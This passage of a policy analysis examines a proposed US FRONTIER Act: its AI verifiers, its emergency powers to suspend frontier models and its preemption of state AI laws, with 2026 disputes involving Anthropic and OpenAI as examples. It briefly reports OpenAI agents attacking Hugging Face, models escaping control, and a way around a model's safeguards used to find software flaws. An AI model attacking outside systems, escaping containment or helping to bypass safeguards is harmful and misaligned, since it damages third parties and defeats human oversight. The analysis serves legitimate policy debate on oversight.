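The terms of these assessments varied because each company set or negotiated them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report. The reviewers, who called their work "relatively lightweight", worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. In METR's longer assessment, published about two weeks later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

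Access seems to be improving. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised evaluators employee-like access. But a company can withdraw a promise, and evaluators have little to bargain with. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have all given it access and tokens.

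A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that such arrangements can be fragile. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

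The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and a company may have good reasons to punish leaks even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But the effect on evaluators could be serious either way, because an outsider with a few weeks in a large company depends on employees to explain which records matter and which official answers are incomplete. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who share that fear will probably answer an evaluator's questions narrowly and volunteer nothing.

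The bill would help by giving verifiers a right to speak to staff, but it has no whistleblower protection for employees who tell a verifier more than the company wants. Congress could make conversations with a licensed verifier confidential and forbid companies from punishing anyone for answering honestly. It could do this without protecting leaks to the press or to competitors.

### Are there enough evaluators?

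Nobody has published a reliable count of people who could do this work, so any estimate is rough. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time and covered one subject. A verifier's report might cover six subjects of comparable size: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, the security of model weights, and governance. Each report would then take about 168 weeks of work. Two reports a year for each of five developers would take about 1,680 weeks, which fewer than 40 full-time specialists could cover. Later reports might take less work because verifiers could reuse their tests, but supplemental reports, management and second opinions could easily double the total.

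The supply is probably similar in size. If each of the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum could spare five to ten experienced people, there would be 60 to 120. Some of them would fail a strict independence test, and others would prefer research to auditing. The European Union's code of practice also requires its signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The Frontier Model Forum still says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

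The shortage is also uneven. Many established firms test computer security, so a verifier could hire one to examine how a developer protects its model weights. Far fewer people can judge both a model's answers about pathogens and what a skilled biologist could do with them. Buck argues that producing facts, for example by attacking a system, takes very different skills from weighing all the evidence about a company, and that it isn't obvious any one organization should do both. The bill would let a verifier divide the work this way by using subcontractors.

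Supporters of a legal mandate argue that it would create the missing supply of evaluators and tests. Few people will train for a profession with no guaranteed customers, and few investors will pay for expensive tests that developers can decline to use. A requirement to hire a verifier would provide steady income, and a license would give newcomers a standard to aim for. The think tank interface, which is based in Europe, makes a similar case for formal rules but also wants governments to support the market with grants and competitions. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no such funding. Its slow timetable would help, since the first assessments might not be due until 2029 and training an experienced engineer or biologist as an evaluator could take much less time.

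But a mandate can produce auditors whose audits are poor, as Gujarat's did. Bogen and colleagues, who set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment, point to a more recent case, a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

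Two verifiers could assess the same model separately to test whether current evaluation methods can support the judgments the bill asks for. Similar conclusions from the same evidence would give the Under Secretary a reason to expand the program. If the verifiers often disagreed, licensing more firms would only let developers choose among more conflicting assessments.

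## When could the government restrict or stop a model?

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other part of the bill lets the government stop a model because it is dangerous. The Secretary could act without a verifier's referral and against any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier that has no auditor or verifier.

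### From a provisional order to a final one

Every emergency order would begin as a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The developer must normally get notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem before the order takes effect. If the Secretary decides the danger is too imminent to wait for these steps, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after the order takes effect, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

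The order must describe the dangerous activity, the restrictions, the timetable for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. It must also describe any change the developer could make to remove the danger.

The developer then has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct it. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill doesn't define. In this example, the developer and the Secretary both use all the time they have:

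| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send the order to four committees of Congress |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the case |
| 44 | Last safe day for the Secretary to issue a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

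A separate rule ends a provisional order seven days after the hearing decision, which here would be day 47, but the 45-day limit comes first. The Secretary therefore has five days, from day 40 to day 44, to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the restriction ends, and the Secretary can't impose it again without materially different facts.

A developer could speed this up by asking for the hearing on day 1. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38, but the developer would have less time to prepare.

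To issue a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the risk exists and give the facts and main reasons for that finding. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the imminent risk is gone. A developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

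If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 trade blog post, argues that the harder test of such a law is whether anyone knows what evidence triggers a shutdown. Requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a year would be a simple improvement.

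### What an order could reach

An order could stop a training run, a public release or a company's internal use of a model. It could also be much narrower. In the earlier example of the model that can break into a company network, the Secretary could suspend only its use for hacking, only access for customers whose identity the developer hasn't checked, or all access until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

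The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and its successors, along with anyone who knows of the order and works with them on the restricted activity. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer would probably be in that last group.

Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. It also covers new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings, even if they took far less than 10^26 operations to train. This closes the distillation gap in the bill's definitions, but only after an emergency has begun. A distilled model that already existed when the Secretary served the order would not be covered unless it was also a modified version of the original or the Secretary named it.

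The rules on whom a suspension order binds are narrower than the rules on which models it covers. The order would not bind a rival that had independently trained a model on the suspended model's answers, or a stranger running a downloaded copy. The Secretary could issue a separate order against the rival only if the rival was itself a frontier developer.

### Penalties for breaking an order

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. That is ten times the maximum for failing to publish a framework or hire a verifier, but a model might still bring in more than that each day. A model that accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would bring in about $18.5 million a day.

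Anyone who willfully breaks an order, or willfully directs or induces someone else to break it, could also go to prison for up to 10 years and pay a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This could apply to an executive who told engineers to keep the model running. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order. The court would have to do so once the government showed a violation, without the usual proof that a fine would be inadequate. In that proceeding, the company could not argue that a final order was invalid.

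### When a developer could go to court

A developer could not ask a court to review a provisional order on ordinary legal grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the provisional order lapsed first, the House bill apparently would not let a court review it at any point. Rep. Lori Trahan's office omits this limit on court review from its summary of section 8.

The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It preserves claims that "this section", or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company claiming that the Secretary suspended its model to punish it for criticizing the president would be challenging one order, not the section. A court might hear the claim anyway, since judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims. But the company would first have to persuade the court that it could hear the case.

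Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order. It would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing but would have no deadline for a ruling. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court paused it. Judges can normally pause a government action if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Under section 8, the court could pause a final order "only if" it determined that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which seems to require a judge to decide the case before pausing the order.

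### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would cover any action whose "purpose or effect" is to restrict the model, even if the risk is only a substantial part of the reason. An action that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

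The clause also limits other laws. On the day the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, announced a rival bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, the department could not use that power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless Lieu's bill expressly referred to section 8 or Congress otherwise made clear that his bill should prevail.

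Congress can clearly limit powers that it gave the president by statute. It is less certain that Congress could bind a president who claimed to be using military powers granted by the Constitution, for example in a war.

The clause's bigger weakness is that it depends on the government's reason for acting. It doesn't cover an official who restricts a model because of an ordinary national security concern or a catastrophic risk that isn't imminent. The federal government's actions against AI companies in 2026 show how much this matters.

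### The ban on Anthropic's products

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the first dispute. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interests of national defense, to make it provide Claude without them.

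Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March.

In August the court ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. It also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand, because the government had shown no urgency. The department's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but a response would have shown that Anthropic had no access to the models once the department had deployed them.

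The exclusivity clause would probably not have applied to the ban, because the government's stated reason was that it couldn't trust the company, not that Claude might soon cause a catastrophe. The clause would not have stopped Hegseth from using the Defense Production Act either, because it covers only limits on a model's use and he was threatening to expand that use.

### The June export directive

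The second dispute is much closer to what section 8 is for. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

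The directive gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Press reports described a more serious concern, that the technique could get the models to find unknown flaws and write working attack code.

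The Commerce Department relied on its powers over exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department cited its authority over emerging technologies and the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Treating remote access to a model as an export was new. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software through the cloud, without receiving the technology itself, was not an export.

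On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Lutnick had signed the directive, and his office would issue any emergency orders under the bill.

If Commerce issued this directive because it feared an imminent cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage, section 8 would have displaced the directive, and Commerce would have had to follow that section instead. The clause would not apply if Commerce feared only that foreign spies would become somewhat better at hacking, so the government could face fewer limits when it acts on a smaller danger. A developer would also have to find out the government's real reason, which is difficult when a directive doesn't state it.

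The clause gives only developers an express right to sue. Legion LegalTech, whose platform depended on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). A customer like Legion would have to sue under some other law.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can also restrict a model by asking its developer to limit the release. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, who called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A policy adviser who works with the major developers said it felt as though companies were "walking on eggshells".

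By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as de facto licensing, although the executive order behind it is supposed to be voluntary.

| Federal action in 2026 | Would the exclusivity clause have blocked it? |
|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic's products and supply chain designation | Probably not, because the stated reason was distrust of the company |
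| Threat to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions | No, because it would not have limited a model's use |
| Export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Only if an imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial reason |
| Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Probably not in practice, because a request has no legal force to remove |
| Unpublished framework for reviewing models | Probably not, because a routine review doesn't depend on an imminent danger |

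Congress could strengthen the clause by making it cover any restriction based on what a frontier model can do, with listed exceptions for export controls and the government's own purchases. It should also require officials to put in writing any request to delay or limit a release, and to report the request to Congress.

### Could a Secretary misuse the power?

As written, section 8 is fairer than the June directive. Under section 8, Anthropic would have received a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, at a hearing, the evidence. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, which section 8 partly provides.

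But the directive lasted only 18 days. The Secretary could have imposed the same restrictions through a provisional order and lifted them before any court could review the evidence. The public might not have seen the order either, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

Anthropic would have had a good argument at the hearing. It said other models offered the same help, so it could have claimed the weapons clause's exception for publicly available assistance. However, the Secretary or someone the Secretary had chosen would have judged that argument.

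A 45-day suspension would be expensive even if the Secretary then dropped the case. The company in the earlier example, whose model earns $18.5 million a day, would lose about $830 million, and the bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order. A Secretary might therefore get concessions just by threatening an order before an important launch. The notice period could make this easier, because a frightened company might use it to agree to changes unrelated to the danger.

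A serious argument for keeping courts out at first is that a judge with a few days to read a technical record might release a dangerous model, and the damage could be permanent. But federal judges already decide urgent cases within days, including cases with classified evidence. A reasonable compromise would keep the order in force while giving the court in Washington a week to decide whether the Secretary had any real evidence and was acting in good faith.

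### Would an order come too late?

The bill's text mostly doesn't support the opposite worry, that the Secretary would have to wait until a catastrophe was about to happen. Its definition of "imminent" requires the risk to be present or impending, but the harm itself can be further off. For example, a gas leak is a present risk even if it doesn't cause an explosion for a month.

Other provisions also suggest a broad reading of "imminent". The Secretary must usually allow time for notice and a remedy, which would make little sense if "imminent" meant within hours. The Secretary can renew an order every 90 days, but only if the risk is still imminent, so the sponsors must have expected some risks to remain imminent for months. A court could still insist on a stricter meaning, because almost any catastrophic risk that exists today is "present" in some sense. A broad reading lets the Secretary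 act earlier but makes the power easier to abuse.

If an order comes too late, it will probably be because the Secretary didn't know about the danger. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped stop the Medicare breach, because OpenAI took almost two months to discover it.

The problem of late notice is worst for open-weight models. A developer may publish its transparency report at the moment of release, so the Secretary might first hear of a dangerous model when anyone can already download it. An order could then stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not recall those already downloaded. Requiring developers to give 30 days' notice before releasing a frontier model's weights would give the Secretary time to act before the weights are public.

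Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, wants to add rules about containing models. Kelley (2026) reported this in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, a month after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Rules for isolating test environments would apply before anything went wrong. They would also be easier to enforce than an emergency order, since an inspector can check whether a test system has internet access without predicting a catastrophe.

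## What would happen to state AI laws?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. This is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and the bill sets no date for it to end. States could not impose new requirements for:

- **Disclosure about catastrophic risk:** how a developer manages catastrophic risks, how its models did in tests for them, or how it trained a model, where that bears on such risks.
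- **Outside auditing and verification:** any assessment by someone other than the developer of how it handles catastrophic risks. This probably includes inspections by the state itself, and any state certificate that a developer would need before releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to a state about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, such as stolen weights or a failed safeguard.

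The bill would leave four kinds of law to the states. They could apply general laws that don't target AI developers, and they could regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems, as long as those rules placed no substantive obligations on developers about building, testing or releasing models. They could also protect minors from harm by AI and set rules for how their own governments buy and use it.

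The three areas closed to states don't include direct safety rules, so a state could probably order developers to isolate their test environments if Congress didn't add the containment rules that Subramanyam wants. But the state could not send in an auditor to check, or require a report when a model escaped. A developer could also argue that the state's rule interfered with the federal scheme, since courts sometimes set aside a state law for that reason even when the federal law doesn't expressly bar it.

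### The broader ban in the June draft

Congress had already rejected a much wider ban. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was narrower than the moratorium but much broader than the July bill. Under the draft, for three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, whatever danger the law addressed.

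According to the news syndicator ArcaMax, Trahan's office acknowledged that this would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. Bullock expected the draft to reach further, because courts often look at a law's effect and not just its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. A state rule about selling chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could obey it only by changing how they train models.

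| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Displaced for three years | Intended targets, with no end date |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Displaced for three years | Probably survives, because it isn't about catastrophic risk |
| Texas's ban on developing AI in order to make illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly displaced for three years | Probably survives, because it isn't about disclosure, audits or incident reports |
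| Laws on chatbots' safety for children | Uncertain | Survive under the exception for minors |

The draft also expressly preserved common-law remedies, such as lawsuits for negligence. The July bill doesn't mention them, but its exception for generally applicable laws should cover them. LawAI warns that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption, beyond the idea that such a law doesn't single out AI.

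California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack should also survive, because it relies on general laws. The remedy is less certain. If a state court told OpenAI to accept an outside monitor, the company could argue that this was an "order" imposing a new obligation on a developer in one of the closed areas.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its four main requirements: developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has nearly the same requirements. So does Illinois's SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026 and also requires yearly outside audits.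 The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from those audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Not enacted |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
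| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Two upper tiers, set by revenue and AI spending over 36 months |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly | Yearly for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
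| Maximum civil penalty for most violations | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, counted daily |

Because the federal bill and the state laws test size differently, some companies would move in or out of the main requirements. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years is large under all three state laws. Under the federal bill it would be in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an auditor. A laboratory with $60 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years is not subject to the states' fullest duties but would be large under the bill. The second kind of company is probably more common, since AI developers tend to spend heavily long before they earn much.

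The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the June draft's penalties, which the July bill kept, might be less strict than the states'. That is true for a company that breaks several rules in one day, because the state laws don't clearly cap the total. The federal penalty is probably harsher for long delays. An incident report filed 26 days late could cost a company up to $26 million under the bill, but might count as a single $1 million violation in California.

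### What each state would gain or lose

California would gain outside audits, faster incident reports and a broader definition of an incident. Its own law counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone is hurt. The state would lose the reports that developers now send to its Office of Emergency Services. The bill would let the state attorney general receive federal reports but gives no role to the officials who would respond to an emergency.

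New York would also gain audits, but it would lose its higher penalties and some of its power to write detailed rules. Bullock points out that the RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services add detail to vague requirements. California has no realistic way to make a developer improve a bare framework that technically covers every required topic, and Bullock cites xAI's as an example. But he doubts that a New York financial regulator could oversee California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

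Illinois would lose its audit requirement, the main innovation in its law, before it had produced any audits. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire a federal auditor, only two months after Illinois's requirement takes effect. The state would also lose direct notice of incidents. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) describes this notice as going to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours.

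The federal audits might not be much better than Illinois's. Bullock worries that auditors in Illinois will compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because developers choose and pay them and the law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards. The June draft of the federal bill required compliance auditors to have a federal license, but the July bill dropped that requirement. Its rules for these auditors closely resemble the wording in Illinois, requiring "generally accepted" practices and "demonstrated competence". The bill would expressly let the Under Secretary set standards for licensed verifiers but not for compliance auditors. For developers that are large but not very large, it would therefore have the same weakness Bullock sees in the Illinois law.

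Some parts of the state laws would probably survive. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier developers and require the companies to let them raise concerns internally and anonymously. These protections should remain because Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. They matter more because the July bill has no whistleblower protections. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file information about their ownership. That information has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a developer could argue that the filing is a form of registration, which the bill restricts in some cases.

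### What is a "new" obligation?

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three laws as the bill's targets, but the bill doesn't name them. It bars states only from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and it doesn't define "new".

Suppose Congress enacts the bill on 1 March 2027, and three months later California sues a developer for failing to publish a framework. The developer argues that the state can no longer enforce SB 53. California answers that the obligation isn't new, because it has existed since January 2026. The developer replies that the bill bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. But California could say that the ban on enforcement applies only to laws that states adopt later, in violation of the bill.

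California could also point out that the June draft barred states from continuing existing laws "in effect", words the sponsors later dropped. A judge might give this little weight, because the draft was never formally introduced. The sponsors' summary is not part of the law either, so a judge who found the law's wording clear could ignore the summary.

"New" could also mean "additional to the federal requirements". A state could then keep any rule that matched the federal one, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting the same incidents, and a company that missed the deadline might face both state and federal penalties. Illinois raises another problem because it passed an audit requirement in 2026 that doesn't begin until 2028. If Congress enacted the bill in between, a court would have to decide whether an obligation dates from when a state passes it or from when companies must first obey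 it.

Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, warns that courts may interpret another untested preemption phrase, "generally applicable", in ways legislators did not expect. "New substantive obligations" carries the same risk. Congress could remove most of the doubt by deleting "new" or listing the laws it means to preempt.

Even without the word "new", part of SB 53 might remain. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a framework. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers disclosure, so it would end the duty to publish the framework, but it would less clearly end the duties to write and follow one. California might still be able to penalize a developer for violating its framework, even if the state couldn't require the developer to publish it.

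### Protection for developers without federal duties

The preemption clause covers far more companies than the federal duties do. For this purpose, the U.S. House text defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, even one for internal use. A start-up whose model used a thousandth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold would have no federal duties, but the clause would still protect it from state rules on the subjects it preempts.

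The protection may well be narrower than it looks. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier developer's* work with a *frontier model*. A small developer's model therefore can't pose a "catastrophic risk" as the bill defines it, however dangerous the model is, and a state law requiring tests of whether that model could help someone make biological weapons would arguably fall outside the clause. The developer would reply that the clause uses the term "an AI model" throughout, not "a frontier model", and that the sponsors must have chosen the broader term deliberately.

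That argument wouldn't help states much with incident reports, because the bill preempts state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting this to catastrophic risk. Suppose a state requires companies that train their own self-driving software to report every crash. Such a company is an AI developer and a crash is a safety incident, so the company could claim that the bill blocks the rule. The state would answer that its law targets carmakers, not AI developers, and would probably win, but Congress surely didn't intend the bill to create disputes over crash reporting.

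Voluntary state programs, such as California's SB 813, are safer because they impose no obligations on developers.

The clause would also take effect before most of the federal duties. The bill gives it no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, here on 1 March 2027:

| Subject | When states would lose power | When the main federal requirement would begin |
|---|---|---|
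| Reports on new models | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Incident reports | 1 March 2027 | When the Under Secretary opens a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
| Safety frameworks and compliance audits | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Licensed verification | 1 March 2027 | A year after the first suitable license, perhaps in 2029 |

If the clause displaced SB 53, a frontier developer that lost control of a model in April 2027 might not have to tell either California or the Commerce Department. Only the duty to alert law enforcement to an imminent danger would remain. If the new office opened late, this gap in reporting would last longer. Congress could close it by letting each state requirement continue until the matching federal one begins.

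### State attorneys general under the federal law

State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules. They could receive incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and verifiers' assessments if they opted in. They could sue over most violations of sections 4 and 5, seeking the same penalties as the federal government and a court order to comply. Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

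This is a real power, and a state such as California has enough lawyers to use it. But it depends on federal officials. States would opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write but isn't required to. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a state might have to sue to take part. Even after states had opted in, the Under Secretary would have no deadline for forwarding an incident report to them.

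The US Attorney General could also take over a case. Before suing, a state must normally notify the Attorney General and supply a copy of its complaint. The state can't sue a company that the federal government has already sued over the same violations, and the state's case stops if the federal government sues later.

Suppose California sues a developer over a report that is 60 days late, for which the maximum penalty is $60 million. A month later, the Justice Department files its own suit over the same delay and settles for $1 million. If the settlement is a binding resolution of the case, California's lawsuit remains on hold permanently. California can resume its suit only if the federal case ends without such a resolution.

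This rule protects companies from paying twice for the same violation, which is fair. But an administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Requiring a judge to approve such settlements, after hearing from the state, would make this harder.

The bill also leaves unclear how much of a verifier's assessment states would see. One provision lets states opt in to receive the assessments, but another has developers send them a redacted copy. Only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General have an express right to the full version. A developer might object to sharing more with states, because the bill exempts assessments held by the Under Secretary from federal freedom-of-information requests but does not mention state public-records laws.

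### The case for one national standard

President Trump argued in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state systems (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a milder version of this argument. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". A model that a company releases in one state is usually available in all of them, so different state rules can make the company prepare several versions of the same report without making anyone safer.

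In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that states can't serve as laboratories for policy if one or two large ones effectively set it for everyone, because companies everywhere must follow the strictest rules. A voter in Ohio would then be affected by California's laws without having a say in who writes them. Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI-related bills across the country, though most bills never become law and many of these have nothing to do with frontier models.

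Bullock opposed the June draft's preemption, but he gives what may be the best reason for federal rules. The federal government has far more money, expertise and legal authority than any state, and only it can manage the national security side of the problem. He argues that it needs to start building a capable regulator now because that takes years. This is a strong case for a federal law, but it doesn't by itself justify blocking state laws, since the Commerce Department could hire experts while California kept SB 53.

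The existing frontier laws are also weak evidence of a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because their laws are so similar and developers operate in all three. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) does describe an emerging patchwork, but the cost of conflicting rules is mostly a prediction about future laws. That prediction could still prove right if other states choose different thresholds or tests.

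### The case for keeping states as a backstop

Supporters of state action reply that states, unlike Congress, have passed frontier safety laws. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* describes states legislating where Congress has not, even after the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws and threatened to withhold grants. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat. Illinois's bill passed with nearly unanimous support.

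State legislators have also been more cautious than Thierer's argument suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law. It presents these laws as a possible blueprint for a federal framework. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this view, because its requirements for what a company's framework and its reports on new models must contain come largely from SB 53.

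Bullock is most concerned about the laws that states haven't passed yet. He sees the three existing laws as a foundation and expects states to pass stronger ones as AI becomes more dangerous. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a federal ban on state laws could leave the country with a 2026 framework long after it stopped being adequate. In an earlier essay, Bullock (2025) argued that Congress can't settle the division of power over AI "in a single stroke".

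The July bill has no end date, which makes this concern more serious. Under the June draft, Congress would have had to revisit the question after three years. Under the July bill, states could not require the audits or reports that the federal government was neglecting, even if a future administration left the Under Secretary's post empty. Some rival bills in Congress would avoid this by letting states keep stronger laws.

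The July bill moves toward a compromise that Bullock proposed. He wrote that it would be "very reasonable" to give up state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The bill's federal rules closely match its preemption of state law in subject, but not in the companies covered or the effective dates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has displaced state law, it has typically put a substantive federal rule in its place. The bill would do that for the largest developers once its duties take effect, but it would shield smaller developers from state laws while imposing few or no federal rules on them.

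The Fortune opinion piece *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) urges legislators not to let the fight over state laws stop a bill it says the country needs. Legislators could narrow the dispute and still keep a national standard for the largest companies. Preemption could apply only to developers with a matching federal duty, start when that duty takes effect, and end if the Commerce Department stops enforcing it.

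## Who supports and opposes the bill, and what are its prospects?

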